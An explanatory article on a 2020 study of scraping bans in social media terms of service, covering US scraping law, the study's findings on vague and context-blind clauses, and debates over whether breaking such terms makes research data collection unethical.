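# "No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers": Casey Fiesler's study of scraping bans in terms of service

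## What is a scraping ban, and what can happen to someone who breaks it?

*No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* (2020), by Casey Fiesler, Nathan Beard and Brian Keegan, is a study of social media sites' rules on collecting data from their pages. Fiesler and Keegan worked at the University of Colorado Boulder and Beard at the University of Maryland. The US National Science Foundation funded the study as part of PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research), a project on the ethics of research with data about people. Researchers disagreed about whether they may break a website's terms of service to collect data, but they had rarely looked at the terms themselves, so Fiesler, Beard and Keegan collected and compared the terms of 116 sites.

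### Scraping and the rules against it

Terms of service (TOS) are the rules a website sets for its users, usually as a contract that users can accept or reject but not negotiate. Many ban scraping, which means using a program to collect data from web pages automatically. Facebook's terms in late 2017, for example, prohibited collecting content without the company's permission by "automated means (such as harvesting bots, robots, spiders, or scrapers)", which are all names for much the same kind of program.

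When a person opens a web page, the browser requests files from the site's server and assembles them into something readable. A scraper sends similar requests from a script, often in a long automatic series, and keeps the data without displaying the page. *Twenty Years of Web Scraping and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (Sellars, 2018) gives examples of how people use scraping. The journalist Alexis Madrigal scraped the names of all 76,897 of Netflix's narrow film genres and worked out from them how the company built its classification. Academics monitoring US government websites discovered that the National Park Service had removed 92 documents about cutting carbon emissions.

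Researchers may not need to scrape if a platform offers an API (application programming interface), an official channel through which programs can request data under conditions the platform sets. Twitter's API made its data so easy to obtain that Twitter became the field's standard object of study, for research on topics from the spread of disease to misinformation. If a platform has no API, or keeps it closed to outsiders, researchers have to copy the material by hand or write a scraper.

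Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in a May 2026 overview of scraping law that this plain text file cannot stop anyone, although some legal scholars now argue that ignoring it could create liability. The file is separate from the TOS and may allow a crawler that the TOS forbid. Sellars listed such conflicts among the problems that courts had yet to resolve.

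### What a site can do about it

A platform's simplest remedy is to close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, which it can do without going to court. Users usually have little idea whether or how a platform will enforce a particular rule. Losing an account may be enough to end a research project that depends on seeing what logged-in users see.

A site that wants to sue would most obviously claim breach of contract. Under California law, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the site must prove that a contract existed, that it kept its own side of the bargain or had an excuse, that the other party broke the contract, and that damage resulted. The first requirement causes the most difficulty. Courts generally uphold an agreement when a user ticks a box or clicks a button to accept the terms. With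 "browsewrap" terms, the site posts the terms, often behind a link, and treats a visit as acceptance. Fiesler and colleagues wrote that such terms may also be valid, and that most courts had enforced TOS with little difficulty. Ropes & Gray are more guarded, writing that courts are reluctant to enforce browsewrap unless the visitor knew of the terms or the site displayed them so plainly that the visitor ought to have known. This matters for scraping because a program that reads public pages without an account never clicks to accept the terms.

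An older claim is trespass to chattels, which protects owners of movable property from harmful interference. Lawyers extended it from physical objects to servers. The site must show that the scraper had no permission and that the scraping damaged the system or impaired its working. A ban in the TOS helps prove only the lack of permission. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California relied on this theory to stop a company from automatically collecting data from eBay. Scholars disagree about how much harm scraping does. Fiesler and colleagues noted that a researcher's program uses a site's resources without bringing the usual benefits of a visitor, while Sellars argued that scraping is not inherently more burdensome than ordinary browsing. This claim would be hard to win against a small, slow academic scraper.

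Researchers feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law. Congress passed it in 1984 to protect a narrow class of government and financial computers, and later widened it to cover practically every computer on the internet. It is a criminal statute, but private parties can sue under it too. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, listed what such a plaintiff must show: that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer "without authorization" or exceeded its authorization, that it thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and that someone lost at least $5,000 within a year. Sellars found that plaintiffs almost always reach that sum, because courts have counted the staff time a company spends investigating the scraper.

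Whether someone has broken the law therefore depends almost entirely on what "authorization" means. If a website's TOS determine who has authorization, then anyone who breaks them commits a federal crime, and the website's lawyers are in effect writing criminal law. *Do the Right Thing*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, observed that a company could then make scraping its site a crime just by adding a "no bots" rule to its TOS.

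Prosecutors have tried to treat TOS violations as crimes under the CFAA. In a 2009 case, they prosecuted a woman who had set up a fake MySpace account, contrary to the site's TOS, and used it in a bullying campaign that ended in a teenager's suicide. In 2011, they charged Aaron Swartz under the CFAA after he wrote a script to download academic articles in bulk from JSTOR, a subscription library. He later took his own life. The Ninth Circuit rejected the government's broad reading of the statute in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). One judge remarked that, under that reading, a short and homely person who claimed online to be tall, dark and handsome could go to prison.

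*Nosal* did not settle the matter, even in the Ninth Circuit. Sellars reviewed 61 opinions from two decades of scraping cases and found that courts first read the CFAA broadly, then narrowly, and then, from 2013, broadly again under a new theory. Under this theory, a site could revoke a scraper's permission, for instance by sending a letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable because it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. By 2018, a few courts had begun to move away from this theory.

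Fiesler and colleagues called the law unsettled as of January 2020, which was fair. They reported that the US government had never used the CFAA to prosecute anyone for breaking TOS in the course of research or journalism. They also reported that in 2017 a trial court had sided with hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, partly on the ground that whoever publishes a website implicitly lets the public read it. (The Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in 2019, which the study does not discuss.) Even so, they thought caution was reasonable, especially where students might be involved. A student who writes and runs a scraper carries the same legal risk as the professor but has less say in whether to take it. They added that researchers in the European Union or China might face further difficulties.

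### From criminal law to contract

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. This meant breaking the sites' rules against false information, so in 2016 they and others challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in court before doing the research. Mislove testified that he was troubled by exposing his students to possible prosecution. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect such a prosecution but would not call one impossible.

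In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the CFAA "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". Because the planned research was therefore not a crime, the judge dismissed the case as moot without ruling on the free speech argument. About a week later, Fiesler announced her own paper to a mailing list of internet researchers in a message titled *TOS & data scraping ethics*, and called the timing a coincidence. The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) noted. It also left website owners free to sue, as the consultancy DisputeSoft concluded from the decision.

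The Supreme Court set the national rule in June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took a bribe to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. By six votes to three, the justices held that this did not violate the CFAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person who is allowed to obtain certain information does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Justice Barrett's opinion, which Project DISCO quotes in *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, describes the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot get into a system, or a part of it. If every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, she wrote, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals".

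After *Van Buren*, breaking a scraping ban is not in itself a federal crime if the ban only limits the purpose for which people may read a page, for example by forbidding them to read it for research. The Court did not say what counts as a gate that blocks access. A password clearly does, but the Court left open whether a written prohibition can. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* lists how a wrongdoer must get around a gate as another open question.

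The Ninth Circuit gave a partial answer in April 2022, when the dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn returned to it. hiQ sold employers reports on which of their staff might be looking for a new job, and LinkedIn had tolerated its scraping for years before demanding in 2017 that it stop. The court distinguished computers that require permission to access from those that don't, and put public LinkedIn profiles in the second group. It concluded that someone who reads a page that requires no permission is probably not acting "without authorization", even if the site's owner objects. The conclusion was tentative because the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, not issuing a final judgment.

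hiQ's victory did it little good. In November 2022 the trial court found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who opened fake accounts on its instructions. hiQ had argued that the agreement contradicted itself, since it also warned members that others could see and copy what they posted. The court replied that such a warning "is not a blessing for third parties" to use forbidden means. Accounts of the case often stop here and report that LinkedIn won on contract, which is slightly too simple. As Neuburger (2022) explains in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, the judge left open whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping, because some of its employees may have known about it as early as October 2014. For the fake accounts, by contrast, ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) reports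 that the court did find hiQ liable. The parties settled the next month. By then, in the summary of Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), hiQ had prevailed on the CFAA as far as public data went and was facing a ruling that it had broken its contract.

A scraping ban in a contract may not cover all scraping. In January 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages and sold the data. Meta argued that Bright Data was bound by the terms because it had advertising accounts on both platforms. The terms governed "your use" of the services, which the judge read as covering only what account holders do while logged in. Visitors without an account never see the terms and so cannot agree to them. An earlier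 Facebook clause had bound visitors "whether or not you are a registered member", but Meta had dropped it. Where the wording was ambiguous, the judge read it against Meta, which had written the contract and offered it without negotiation. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that the ban still applied after Bright Data closed its accounts, which would have meant that anyone who joined Facebook for a few minutes gave up the right to scrape its public pages for life.

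This ruling helps researchers who scrape public pages while logged out, but it is one trial judge's reading of one company's terms. The court found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in to an account, and a researcher who logs in to collect data does not have that defense. Meta had already won a contract claim against another firm, BrandTotal, over automated collection from the same two platforms. Separately, some contract claims fail because they duplicate federal copyright law.

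In May 2026 Ropes & Gray described contract as the primary legal tool against scraping public pages, and companies that gather data to train AI now face contract claims too, as in Reddit's suit against Anthropic. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity fits this pattern, although it concerned an AI shopping assistant rather than a scraper. Amazon had obtained an order under the CFAA and a similar California law to keep the assistant out of its store. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order because it found that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's software as a tool. The judges limited their ruling to the facts of the case and repeated the warning from *Nosal* about turning everyday activity into crime. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that claims for breach of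 TOS remain open, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service.

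## What did the study examine, and what did it find?

Fiesler and colleagues examined the TOS of 116 social media sites to see what rules researchers might be breaking. To avoid picking the sites themselves, they started from Wikipedia's list of social networking websites, which had 165 entries in October 2017. They kept the sites that were still running, had TOS, and were mentioned in at least one published paper, based on a Google Scholar search for the site's name. The remaining sites ranged from Facebook, Twitter and China's Sina Weibo to small communities such as Ravelry, for knitters, and WriteAPrisoner. The researchers collected each site's TOS as they stood in November 2017 and used Google Translate for any that were not in English. The documents averaged 5,520 words each, or about 640,000 in total.

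Two of the researchers began with open coding, reading some of the documents without fixed categories to learn how sites word and arrange such clauses. They then compared notes and wrote keywords and guidelines for finding the relevant passages, drawing partly on Fiesler's legal training. They supplemented the keyword search with manual checks. A clause counted as a data collection provision if it dealt with whether a user or visitor may collect data from the site, automatically or by hand, for any purpose and with any kind of data. The researchers settled on categories only after finding these clauses, and they discussed any disagreements about how to label them.

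The study found provisions about data collection in the terms of service of 91 of the 116 sites, or 78%. Its definition covered clauses that allow collection as well as clauses that forbid it, but all four categories identified in the coding are restrictions.

### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Sites | Share of the 116 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated collection | 63 | 54% | Facebook: no collecting content "using automated means" without permission |
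| No collection, method unstated | 47 | 41% | Several sites: users may not "collect and store" information |
| Collection only with permission | 24 | 21% | Gaia Online: no automated access "without our express written permission" |
| No manual collection | 14 | 12% | Academia.edu: no copying of profiles, even by "manual work" |

The counts add up to 148 on only 91 sites because one document can contain several kinds of restriction. LinkedIn's user agreement of May 2017, which hiQ filed as an exhibit in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2017), is an example. One clause forbids members to scrape or copy other people's profiles by any means, another forbids them to collect any information without LinkedIn's consent, and two more forbid bots and scripts.

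Permission clauses differ in whose permission they require. Gaia Online, a gaming and forum site, asked researchers to get the company's permission. Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site, required the "express permission" of the users whose identifiable information someone wanted to collect. Under that rule, a researcher collecting such information from ten thousand accounts would have to ask every account holder.

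Of the 91 sites with any provision on data collection, 63 explicitly banned automated collection. The other 28 restricted collection in some other way, which a researcher could easily miss by searching their TOS only for words such as "bot" or "scraper".

The smallest category may be the most surprising, because researchers sometimes copy material by hand thinking this keeps them within the rules, but 14 sites prohibited it. Hand copying was probably risky on more sites than that, since a rule that nobody may "collect and store" information, read literally, also covers copying and pasting.

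Bans on copying by hand also offer evidence of why sites restrict data collection. In *Scraping*, a guide to the licenses that publishers offer libraries, Samberg gives several reasons why publishers dislike crawlers, including that many requests at once can slow their systems, bulk downloading can look like hacking, and a bulk copy is easy to pass on. The first two reasons don't apply to a person copying by hand, who puts no more load on the server than any other reader. Fiesler and colleagues concluded that a site with such a ban doesn't want anyone to collect the data. That is a fair inference for the 14 sites, though it doesn't show whether they were protecting their users' privacy or their own business. Such bans still exist. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), TikTok's terms for researchers prohibit "scraping or manual extraction" outside its official research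 tools.

Fiesler and colleagues illustrate this category with a clause they attribute to Academia.edu, a site where academics share papers, but the same sentence appears word for word in the LinkedIn agreement that hiQ filed. Either one company borrowed the other's wording, which is fairly common in TOS, or the quotation is misattributed. The point about hand copying holds in either case, since LinkedIn was also in the sample.

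### Vague, inconsistent and silent about purpose

Fiesler and colleagues had three complaints about the provisions, some stronger than others, and used them to argue that TOS alone should not decide whether collecting data is ethical. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites the study to support the view that these contracts often contain ambiguous or inconsistent language.

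The first is vagueness, much of it caused by the word "personal". Provisions on 32 sites mentioned personal data or personal information, and some of those sites restricted nothing else. The word at least suggests that those sites were not worried about server load, which is the same whether or not the data are personal. VampireFreaks, a goth community, gave examples of what counted as personal, ranging from credit card numbers to a user's name, likeness or biography, and added that the list was not exhaustive. Since a social media profile consists largely of those last three, the clause could cover most of what a researcher would want. A narrower reading would limit "personal" to whatever identifies someone. Fiesler and colleagues pointed out that this may miss what people care about, since an earlier study of attitudes to research on social media found that people worried about, among other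 things, whether the content was embarrassing.

The second complaint, inconsistency, partly concerns the names of tools. The word "automated" appeared on 45 sites, "bot" or "robot" on 40, "scrape" on 36, "spider" on 34, "script" on 19, "crawl" on 18, "mine" on 15 and "harvest" on 13 (the counts include variants such as "scraper" and "scraping"). Fiesler and colleagues found no difference in meaning among these terms. They suspected that lawyers were listing everything that might apply, and noticed that four sites, Academia.edu, Delicious, GovLoop and FetLife, used the same list. If one site bans spiders and another bans crawlers, a reader may wonder whether the second site allows spiders.

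In most cases this probably does little harm, because a list that ends in "or other automated means" covers every tool, whatever its name. The risk is greater where a list has no such ending, or where a site uses the words to mean different things. Medium, a blogging platform outside the sample, did so in its 2018 terms. Quoted in the blog post *More scraping ethics gone awry* (2018), they allowed "crawling" that followed the site's robots.txt file but prohibited "scraping". Facebook's *How We Combat Scraping* (2021), however, describes crawling as the form of scraping that makes search engines possible, so someone who learned the words from one company would misread the other's rules.

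The sites used "content" and "data" just as loosely. Many provisions restricted sharing as well as collecting. Meetup, for instance, told users not to distribute any part of its platform, "including any data, or Content of others", although sharing other people's content is much of what social media is for. Fiesler and colleagues suggested that the sites might have meant to distinguish between sharing a post on the platform, which usually keeps it in something like its original setting, and collecting data, which takes them out of that setting, but the provisions did not state this distinction.

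Restrictions on sharing data create a further difficulty for scientists. Some research communities expect or require authors to publish their datasets, which may amount to admitting a breach of TOS. If the dataset stayed private, a paper could disguise the site's name so that nobody would know which terms applied. Fiesler and colleagues worried that authors would avoid mentioning TOS in their methods sections, even when they believed they had complied, because they could not be sure they had.

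The strongest of the three complaints is that most provisions take no account of context. Fiesler's talk *Data is People* lists the missing factors: the kind of data, the users' expectations and norms, who is collecting the data, and how they will use it. A rule against using "any robot, spider, scraper or other automated means" to access a site applies equally to a rival company copying the whole site and to a doctoral student counting hashtags.

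Only four sites mentioned any purpose more specific than collecting or copying data. Two of them, Ning and GovLoop, made an exception for search engines and for non-commercial public archives that obeyed their robots.txt files. They also exempted "well-behaved" web services, but reserved the right to define that term. These were the only explicit exceptions based on purpose in the sample, and no site made one for academic research.

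FetLife, a social network for people interested in kink, was one of the few sites to name a forbidden purpose. It barred members from doing "any academic or corporate research" without written consent from BitLove, the company behind it. This rule was separate from its ban on automated collection and arguably reached further, since it would also stop a researcher from recruiting interview subjects on the site. Fiesler and colleagues gave FetLife some credit for the rule, because researchers could understand it even if they disliked it, and whoever wrote it had evidently thought about them. Readers of the other sites' terms cannot tell whether the company objected to research or was only trying to keep out aggregators.

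The permission clauses leave some room for context, though the study does not discuss this. A platform can ask what the data are for before it answers a request. But the clauses the study quotes do not indicate how a platform would decide, and a researcher has no right to an answer.

### Copying public posts from four sites

A researcher who wants to study how people write about losing a job could copy three hundred public posts by hand or write a script to collect thousands. This example considers only what the clauses from 2017 would forbid, not whether she has legally agreed to each site's terms.

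On Facebook, collecting the three hundred posts with the script breaks the rule unless the company has given permission, but copying them into her spreadsheet by hand does not, because the clause covers only automated means. Under another passage in Facebook's terms from that period, posting with the "Public" setting meant "allowing everyone, including people off of Facebook, to access and use that information". In 2021 the company also said that scraping without permission breaks its terms but that the data are "not necessarily off-limits".

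If the study attributed its quotation correctly, Academia.edu doesn't allow her to use either method. The quoted clause forbids scraping or copying "profiles and information of others through any means", and a post about losing a job is surely information about its writer.

Delicious's terms are harder to apply. Their list of prohibited tools rules out the script. If she copies by hand, she needs each user's permission to take anything "personally identifiable". Even without a username, the text of a public post can be enough to find its author through a search engine. Fiesler's talk cites a 2018 study by John Ayers and colleagues of medical papers that used Twitter data. It found that 72% of the papers quoted at least one tweet, and the quotations led back to a user 84% of the time. If searchable text counts as identifiable, she needs permission even if she leaves out the usernames.

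TravBuddy, a site for travelers, had a clause that read, "You are not allowed to collect or store personal information about other users." The clause did not mention method, so it applied equally to collecting with a script and copying into a spreadsheet by hand. Its scope depended on the meaning of "personal information", which Fiesler and colleagues thought could be anything from contact details to photos to personal anecdotes. If the phrase includes anecdotes, a researcher can collect almost nothing of interest, but if it means only contact details, she can collect all the posts as long as she leaves those out. Both readings fit the wording, so whether she goes ahead would depend on how cautious she is.

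This supports the study's conclusions better than the counts do. A researcher who wanted to follow every rule exactly would still have to guess what the rules meant on two of the four sites.

### How far to trust the counts

Fiesler and colleagues admitted that Wikipedia's list was an imperfect starting point. It left out YouTube and Reddit, one of the sites that researchers use most. They preferred the list to their own judgment of what counts as social media, which is reasonable, but it limited the sample to sites that Wikipedia's editors had listed. The Google Scholar filter does not narrow the sample much, because a paper can mention a site without using its data, and a search for the name of one sampled site, Tagged, will return many papers about something else.

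Each site also counts once, whatever its size, so WriteAPrisoner has the same weight as Facebook. The share of sites with a provision, 78%, is therefore a poor measure of how much research such provisions affect, which depends far more on the terms of a few large platforms.

Google Translate can probably convey that a site forbids automated collection, but it is a poor guide to whether the original distinguished a crawler from a spider, or content from data. The study found these distinctions missing. The paper does not report how many documents were translated, so it is hard to judge how much translation affects the results.

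The paper also does not report how often the two coders agreed before they discussed their differences. Qualitative researchers often omit this measure, and settling disagreements by discussion is a respectable method, but some of these clauses are hard to classify. LinkedIn's rule against collecting information without its consent could count as "permission", "no collection", or both. The same LinkedIn agreement forbade copying data "in connection with a competitive service", which looks like a restriction on purpose, a kind the study found on only four sites. (LinkedIn was about to update its agreement, so the November version may have been different.) Another pair of coders might well have produced somewhat different numbers, but they are unlikely to have found exceptions for academic research on dozens of sites where the first pair had missed them.

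The counts cover only terms of service, so the 25 sites without a provision did not necessarily allow scraping. A site can also restrict it in its robots.txt file or in separate terms for developers or researchers, which is where TikTok put its ban on manual extraction.

Finally, the data are nine years old. Fiesler and colleagues warned in 2020 that many of the provisions had very likely changed already, and that nobody should use their table of sites to decide what a platform allows. Facebook has since rewritten the clause they quoted. The rule on its *Automated data collection* page for developers now bans accessing or collecting data "from our Products using automated means", and no longer lists robots, spiders and scrapers after those words.

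## Does breaking a site's terms make data collection unethical?

Fiesler and colleagues argued that even when a site's TOS clearly ban a researcher's script, she can't tell from the ban alone whether running it is wrong. Anyone who decides by the TOS alone assumes that breaking them is wrong in itself and that nothing else could make data collection wrong. Fiesler and colleagues rejected both assumptions, mostly through examples.

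### Justified breaches and harmful compliance

Audits for discrimination are the best evidence that breaking a site's terms can be right. To test hiring sites for bias, the researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* would have had to break the sites' ban on false information. If that ban settled the ethical question, a company could rule out legitimate investigations by adding a sentence to its terms, even though the job seekers who might face discrimination had no say in writing it.

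Fiesler and colleagues also imagined a platform that allows academic research only if the findings make the company look good. That condition would probably be legal, but few people would blame a researcher who ignored it. A real platform could get a similar result more subtly by choosing which researchers receive its data.

Samaritans Radar, by contrast, complied with Twitter's terms but still alarmed people. The app, from a British suicide-prevention charity, let Twitter users monitor their friends' tweets without the friends' consent and alerted users to any that suggested a risk of suicide. Its creators dismissed legal and ethical concerns, arguing that tweets are public and that the app followed Twitter's terms and API policies. Critics worried about misuse. A bully, for example, could have used the app to learn when a victim was most vulnerable. The project closed under public pressure.

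People who post pictures of their faces probably do not expect researchers to use them in experiments on detecting sexual orientation, as some have done. Fiesler and colleagues wrote that many platforms have no terms discouraging the collection of such pictures, but the lack of a rule would hardly make the experiment acceptable. Their claim about platforms is a little surprising, since they also found that most sites restrict data collection, but the argument holds even if only one site lacks such a rule.

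Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used data from millions of Facebook users to build psychological profiles, partly to influence voters, is a messier example. The collection began as academic work, and researchers had earlier collected nearly identical data with consent. Fiesler and colleagues therefore traced much of the outcry to what the firm did with the data and how little users knew about it. But Facebook said that passing the data to the firm broke its rules, so this was not harm done within the terms. The case better shows that someone who checks only whether she may collect data can miss the harm that comes later.

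The examples show that a good enough reason can outweigh a ban on scraping, and that obeying the terms does not by itself make data collection ethical. A ban can still be one reason among several against collecting the data, because a researcher who agreed not to scrape needs a better reason to do so than one who never agreed. "No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers" concludes only that TOS should not be the "sole deciding factor". In her message to internet researchers, Fiesler went further and called TOS "inappropriate for ethical decisions in either direction", which the examples do not support.

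### What to ask instead

Fiesler and colleagues wanted researchers to consider context that most terms don't address, including the kind of data and what the site's users expect. The best evidence that context matters came from a survey that Fiesler and Proferes published in 2018. In July 2016 they recruited Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $1.50 each. They removed careless responses, which left 368, and analyzed the 268 from people whose main account was public. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be if a study used one of their tweets in various circumstances.

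| A study uses your tweet, and... | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| it is one of millions | 21% | 53% |
| it is one of a few dozen | 47% | 29% |
| the paper quotes it without your username | 26% | 48% |
| the paper quotes it with your username | 56% | 22% |
| you had since deleted it | 64% | 16% |
| nobody tells you | 67% | 17% |

The rest were neutral. All these tweets were public when people posted them, yet the share of respondents who were uncomfortable ranged from 21% to 67% depending on the circumstances. A typical clause on data collection mentions none of those circumstances. The respondents were mostly American and were answering hypothetical questions, so the spread matters more than the exact percentages.

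Most respondents (65%) thought that researchers should not be able to use tweets without the user's permission, although 53% would have given it to a university researcher who asked, and only 14% would have refused outright. Twitter's privacy policy stated that universities might analyze public tweets, so a researcher who respected these users' wishes would have had to do more than Twitter required. Judging data collection by users' expectations instead of a site's terms will sometimes rule out research that the terms allow.

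Fiesler and colleagues suggested asking a community's moderators or members what they expect. That should work well for a knitting forum, but Twitter has no obvious person or group who could speak for its users.

### Reasons to follow the terms anyway

Some people think researchers should keep to terms they have agreed to. The usual reply is that users cannot negotiate the terms and hardly ever read them. That is a better excuse for an ordinary user than for a researcher who has looked up the scraping clause and then clicked "I agree".

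Breaking the terms can also be unfair to other researchers. In *Breaking Bad (Terms of Service)*, Snickars quotes the professor Amy Bruckman, who describes people giving up a study because they believe they cannot violate the terms, only for someone else to do the same study and publish it without objection from reviewers. She proposed that reviewers reject such papers unless they contain a clear ethical justification. Her rule fits the examples above well, since it would allow a discrimination audit but not a study that broke the terms merely because the researcher found the API inconvenient.

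Gelinas and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should follow a site's terms of service because the terms establish "reasonable expectations" for its users. Fiesler and colleagues replied that terms which hardly anyone reads or understands cannot shape what people expect. The Twitter survey supports their reply. In it, 61% of respondents had not known that researchers use tweets. On a separate question, 43% believed that researchers may not use a tweet without permission, and almost a quarter of those who explained why thought that Twitter's terms forbade it.

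People can be entitled to rely on rules they have never read, as hotel guests rely on fire regulations. If a site promised its members that it would keep scrapers out, that promise would deserve some weight even if few members knew about it. But most scraping bans are not promises to members. Fiesler and colleagues, citing Halavais, note that the platform imposes the ban, not the users who created the data.

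Halavais (2019), in *Overcoming terms of service*, proposed that researchers work with users instead of platform owners, for example by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that sends researchers data from their web activity. But Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *Web Scraping for Research*, warn that volunteers who have accepted a platform's terms may face claims for breaking them, and that data about social ties also involve people who never agreed to take part.

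The load on a site's servers is easier to deal with. Allen and colleagues argued in 2008 that the benefits of research probably outweigh the minor burden of extra traffic, and a scraper can reduce that burden by sending requests slowly. Fiesler and colleagues objected that this comparison covers mainly harm to the platform and leaves out harm to its users.

A harder problem is that the person weighing a study's benefits against the terms usually wants to do the study, and so will easily believe the work is important. Case-by-case judgment also gives little protection to a student whose professor asks for a scraper. The student could object by pointing to a written rule, but would find it much harder to tell the professor that he has misjudged the context. Fiesler and colleagues' advice to be thoughtful and examine each situation does not solve these problems.

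### Four breaches at a patient community

Chiauzzi and Wicks, in *Digital Trespass* (2019), describe what happened when researchers relied on their own judgment at PatientsLikeMe, a site where more than 600,000 people share details of their illnesses. Both worked for the company and acknowledged the conflict of interest. They chose four cases from a 12-year period in which the company typically found one or two cases a year.

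In 2009 Nielsen Media, a market research company, copied about 5% of the site's mood disorder forum for a client. Around 2014 computer scientists at a European university published a member's account of an HIV diagnosis word for word in a paper about protecting people from identification. Searching for the text on the site quickly revealed who had written it. Another European team, studying whether people read terms of use, had 20 students register accounts and enter fake data into a system that patients and health professionals use to guide treatment. Most of the students had not read the terms.

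The most serious case involved computer scientists at an Asian university who were building a neural network to distinguish drug side effects from symptoms of the illness. When PatientsLikeMe closed the account they were scraping from, more accounts appeared, and the company eventually traced over 50 to the same region. The team collected data from more than 5,000 users. They denied having used multiple accounts, then conceded that "maybe" an intern had done it. The conference retracted the paper.

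Several of these researchers found their own reasons convincing. Two teams said they had used only public parts of the site, which was untrue, and the neural network team felt that its work was "far" from medical data. The worry about self-serving judgment is therefore justified, as is the worry about students, since an intern was so readily blamed.

But breaking the terms does little to explain what was wrong. Publishing the HIV quotation and feeding false data to sick people would have been wrong even without any terms. The terms mattered most in the neural network case, where the login and the repeated account closures made it obvious that the scrapers were unwelcome. The site's ban on automated access is no more sensitive to context than the clauses Fiesler and colleagues criticized.

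The company also had its own interests, since it earned money from research partnerships. Fiesler and colleagues give a different account of what seems to be the Nielsen incident, in which members were alarmed to realize that the company had objected to protect its ownership of the content, not their privacy. Many had not realized that their data would go beyond PatientsLikeMe. Chiauzzi and Wicks report that about 200 members closed their accounts after the company told them about the scraping, but they don't say whether the scraper or the company had upset those members more.

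Even so, Chiauzzi and Wicks recommend that researchers either certify to an ethics board that they are complying with a site's terms or justify why they are not. This is close to Bruckman's proposal, and Fiesler and colleagues' examples give no reason to reject it. It also partly answers the worry about self-serving judgment, because the researcher has to convince the board.

### Who checks the justification

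At US universities, the obvious body to judge the ethics of scraping is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects, but many IRBs do not see this as their job. Fiesler and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Vitak and others in which only a third of IRB respondents thought that boards should review studies that scrape web data, and 5% thought that scraping should require informed consent.

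In a November 2025 guide in *Big Data & Society*, Brown and colleagues expect researchers to scrape more as platforms close their official channels for data access. Twitter ended free academic access to its API in 2023, and comparable access would have cost roughly $500,000 a year. They say IRBs usually treat studies of public posts as exempt or as not involving human subjects, and generally do not consider the legal risks of scraping. University lawyers do consider those risks, but they represent the university rather than the researcher. Brown and colleagues suggest that a researcher planning something legally risky may want to hire her own lawyer, but this advice is of little help to most students.

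The 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, included a reminder that the law prohibits violating license agreements in most circumstances. Many researchers took this to cover TOS. The 2018 revision dropped the reminder and allows organizations to restrict access to their data "so long as the restrictions are consistent with other principles in the Code". Fiesler and colleagues inferred from this that some restrictions could violate the code. The ACM also accepts that a compelling ethical justification can support breaking a rule, so like Bruckman, it expects people who break one to have a reason.

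Fiesler returned to the question in April 2026 in a column about breaking terms of service to collect data. Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2026), in *Research Ethics*, start from the difference between ethics and law and recall the dilemma of stealing to feed the poor. If breaking a scraping ban is like stealing for that reason, it needs a morally compelling purpose. This requirement is closer to the conclusion of the 2020 paper than to Fiesler's message about that paper.

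### A right to scrape in the European Union

In the European Union, the largest platforms no longer have sole control over who can collect the data that are publicly accessible on their sites. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires them to give certain researchers access to these data without undue delay. According to Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, these researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and use them only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights. They do not have to live in the EU.

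On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that this was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act and that €40 million of the fine concerned researchers' access to data. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) quotes X's terms, which took almost no account of context, banning scraping "in any form, for any purpose without our prior written consent".

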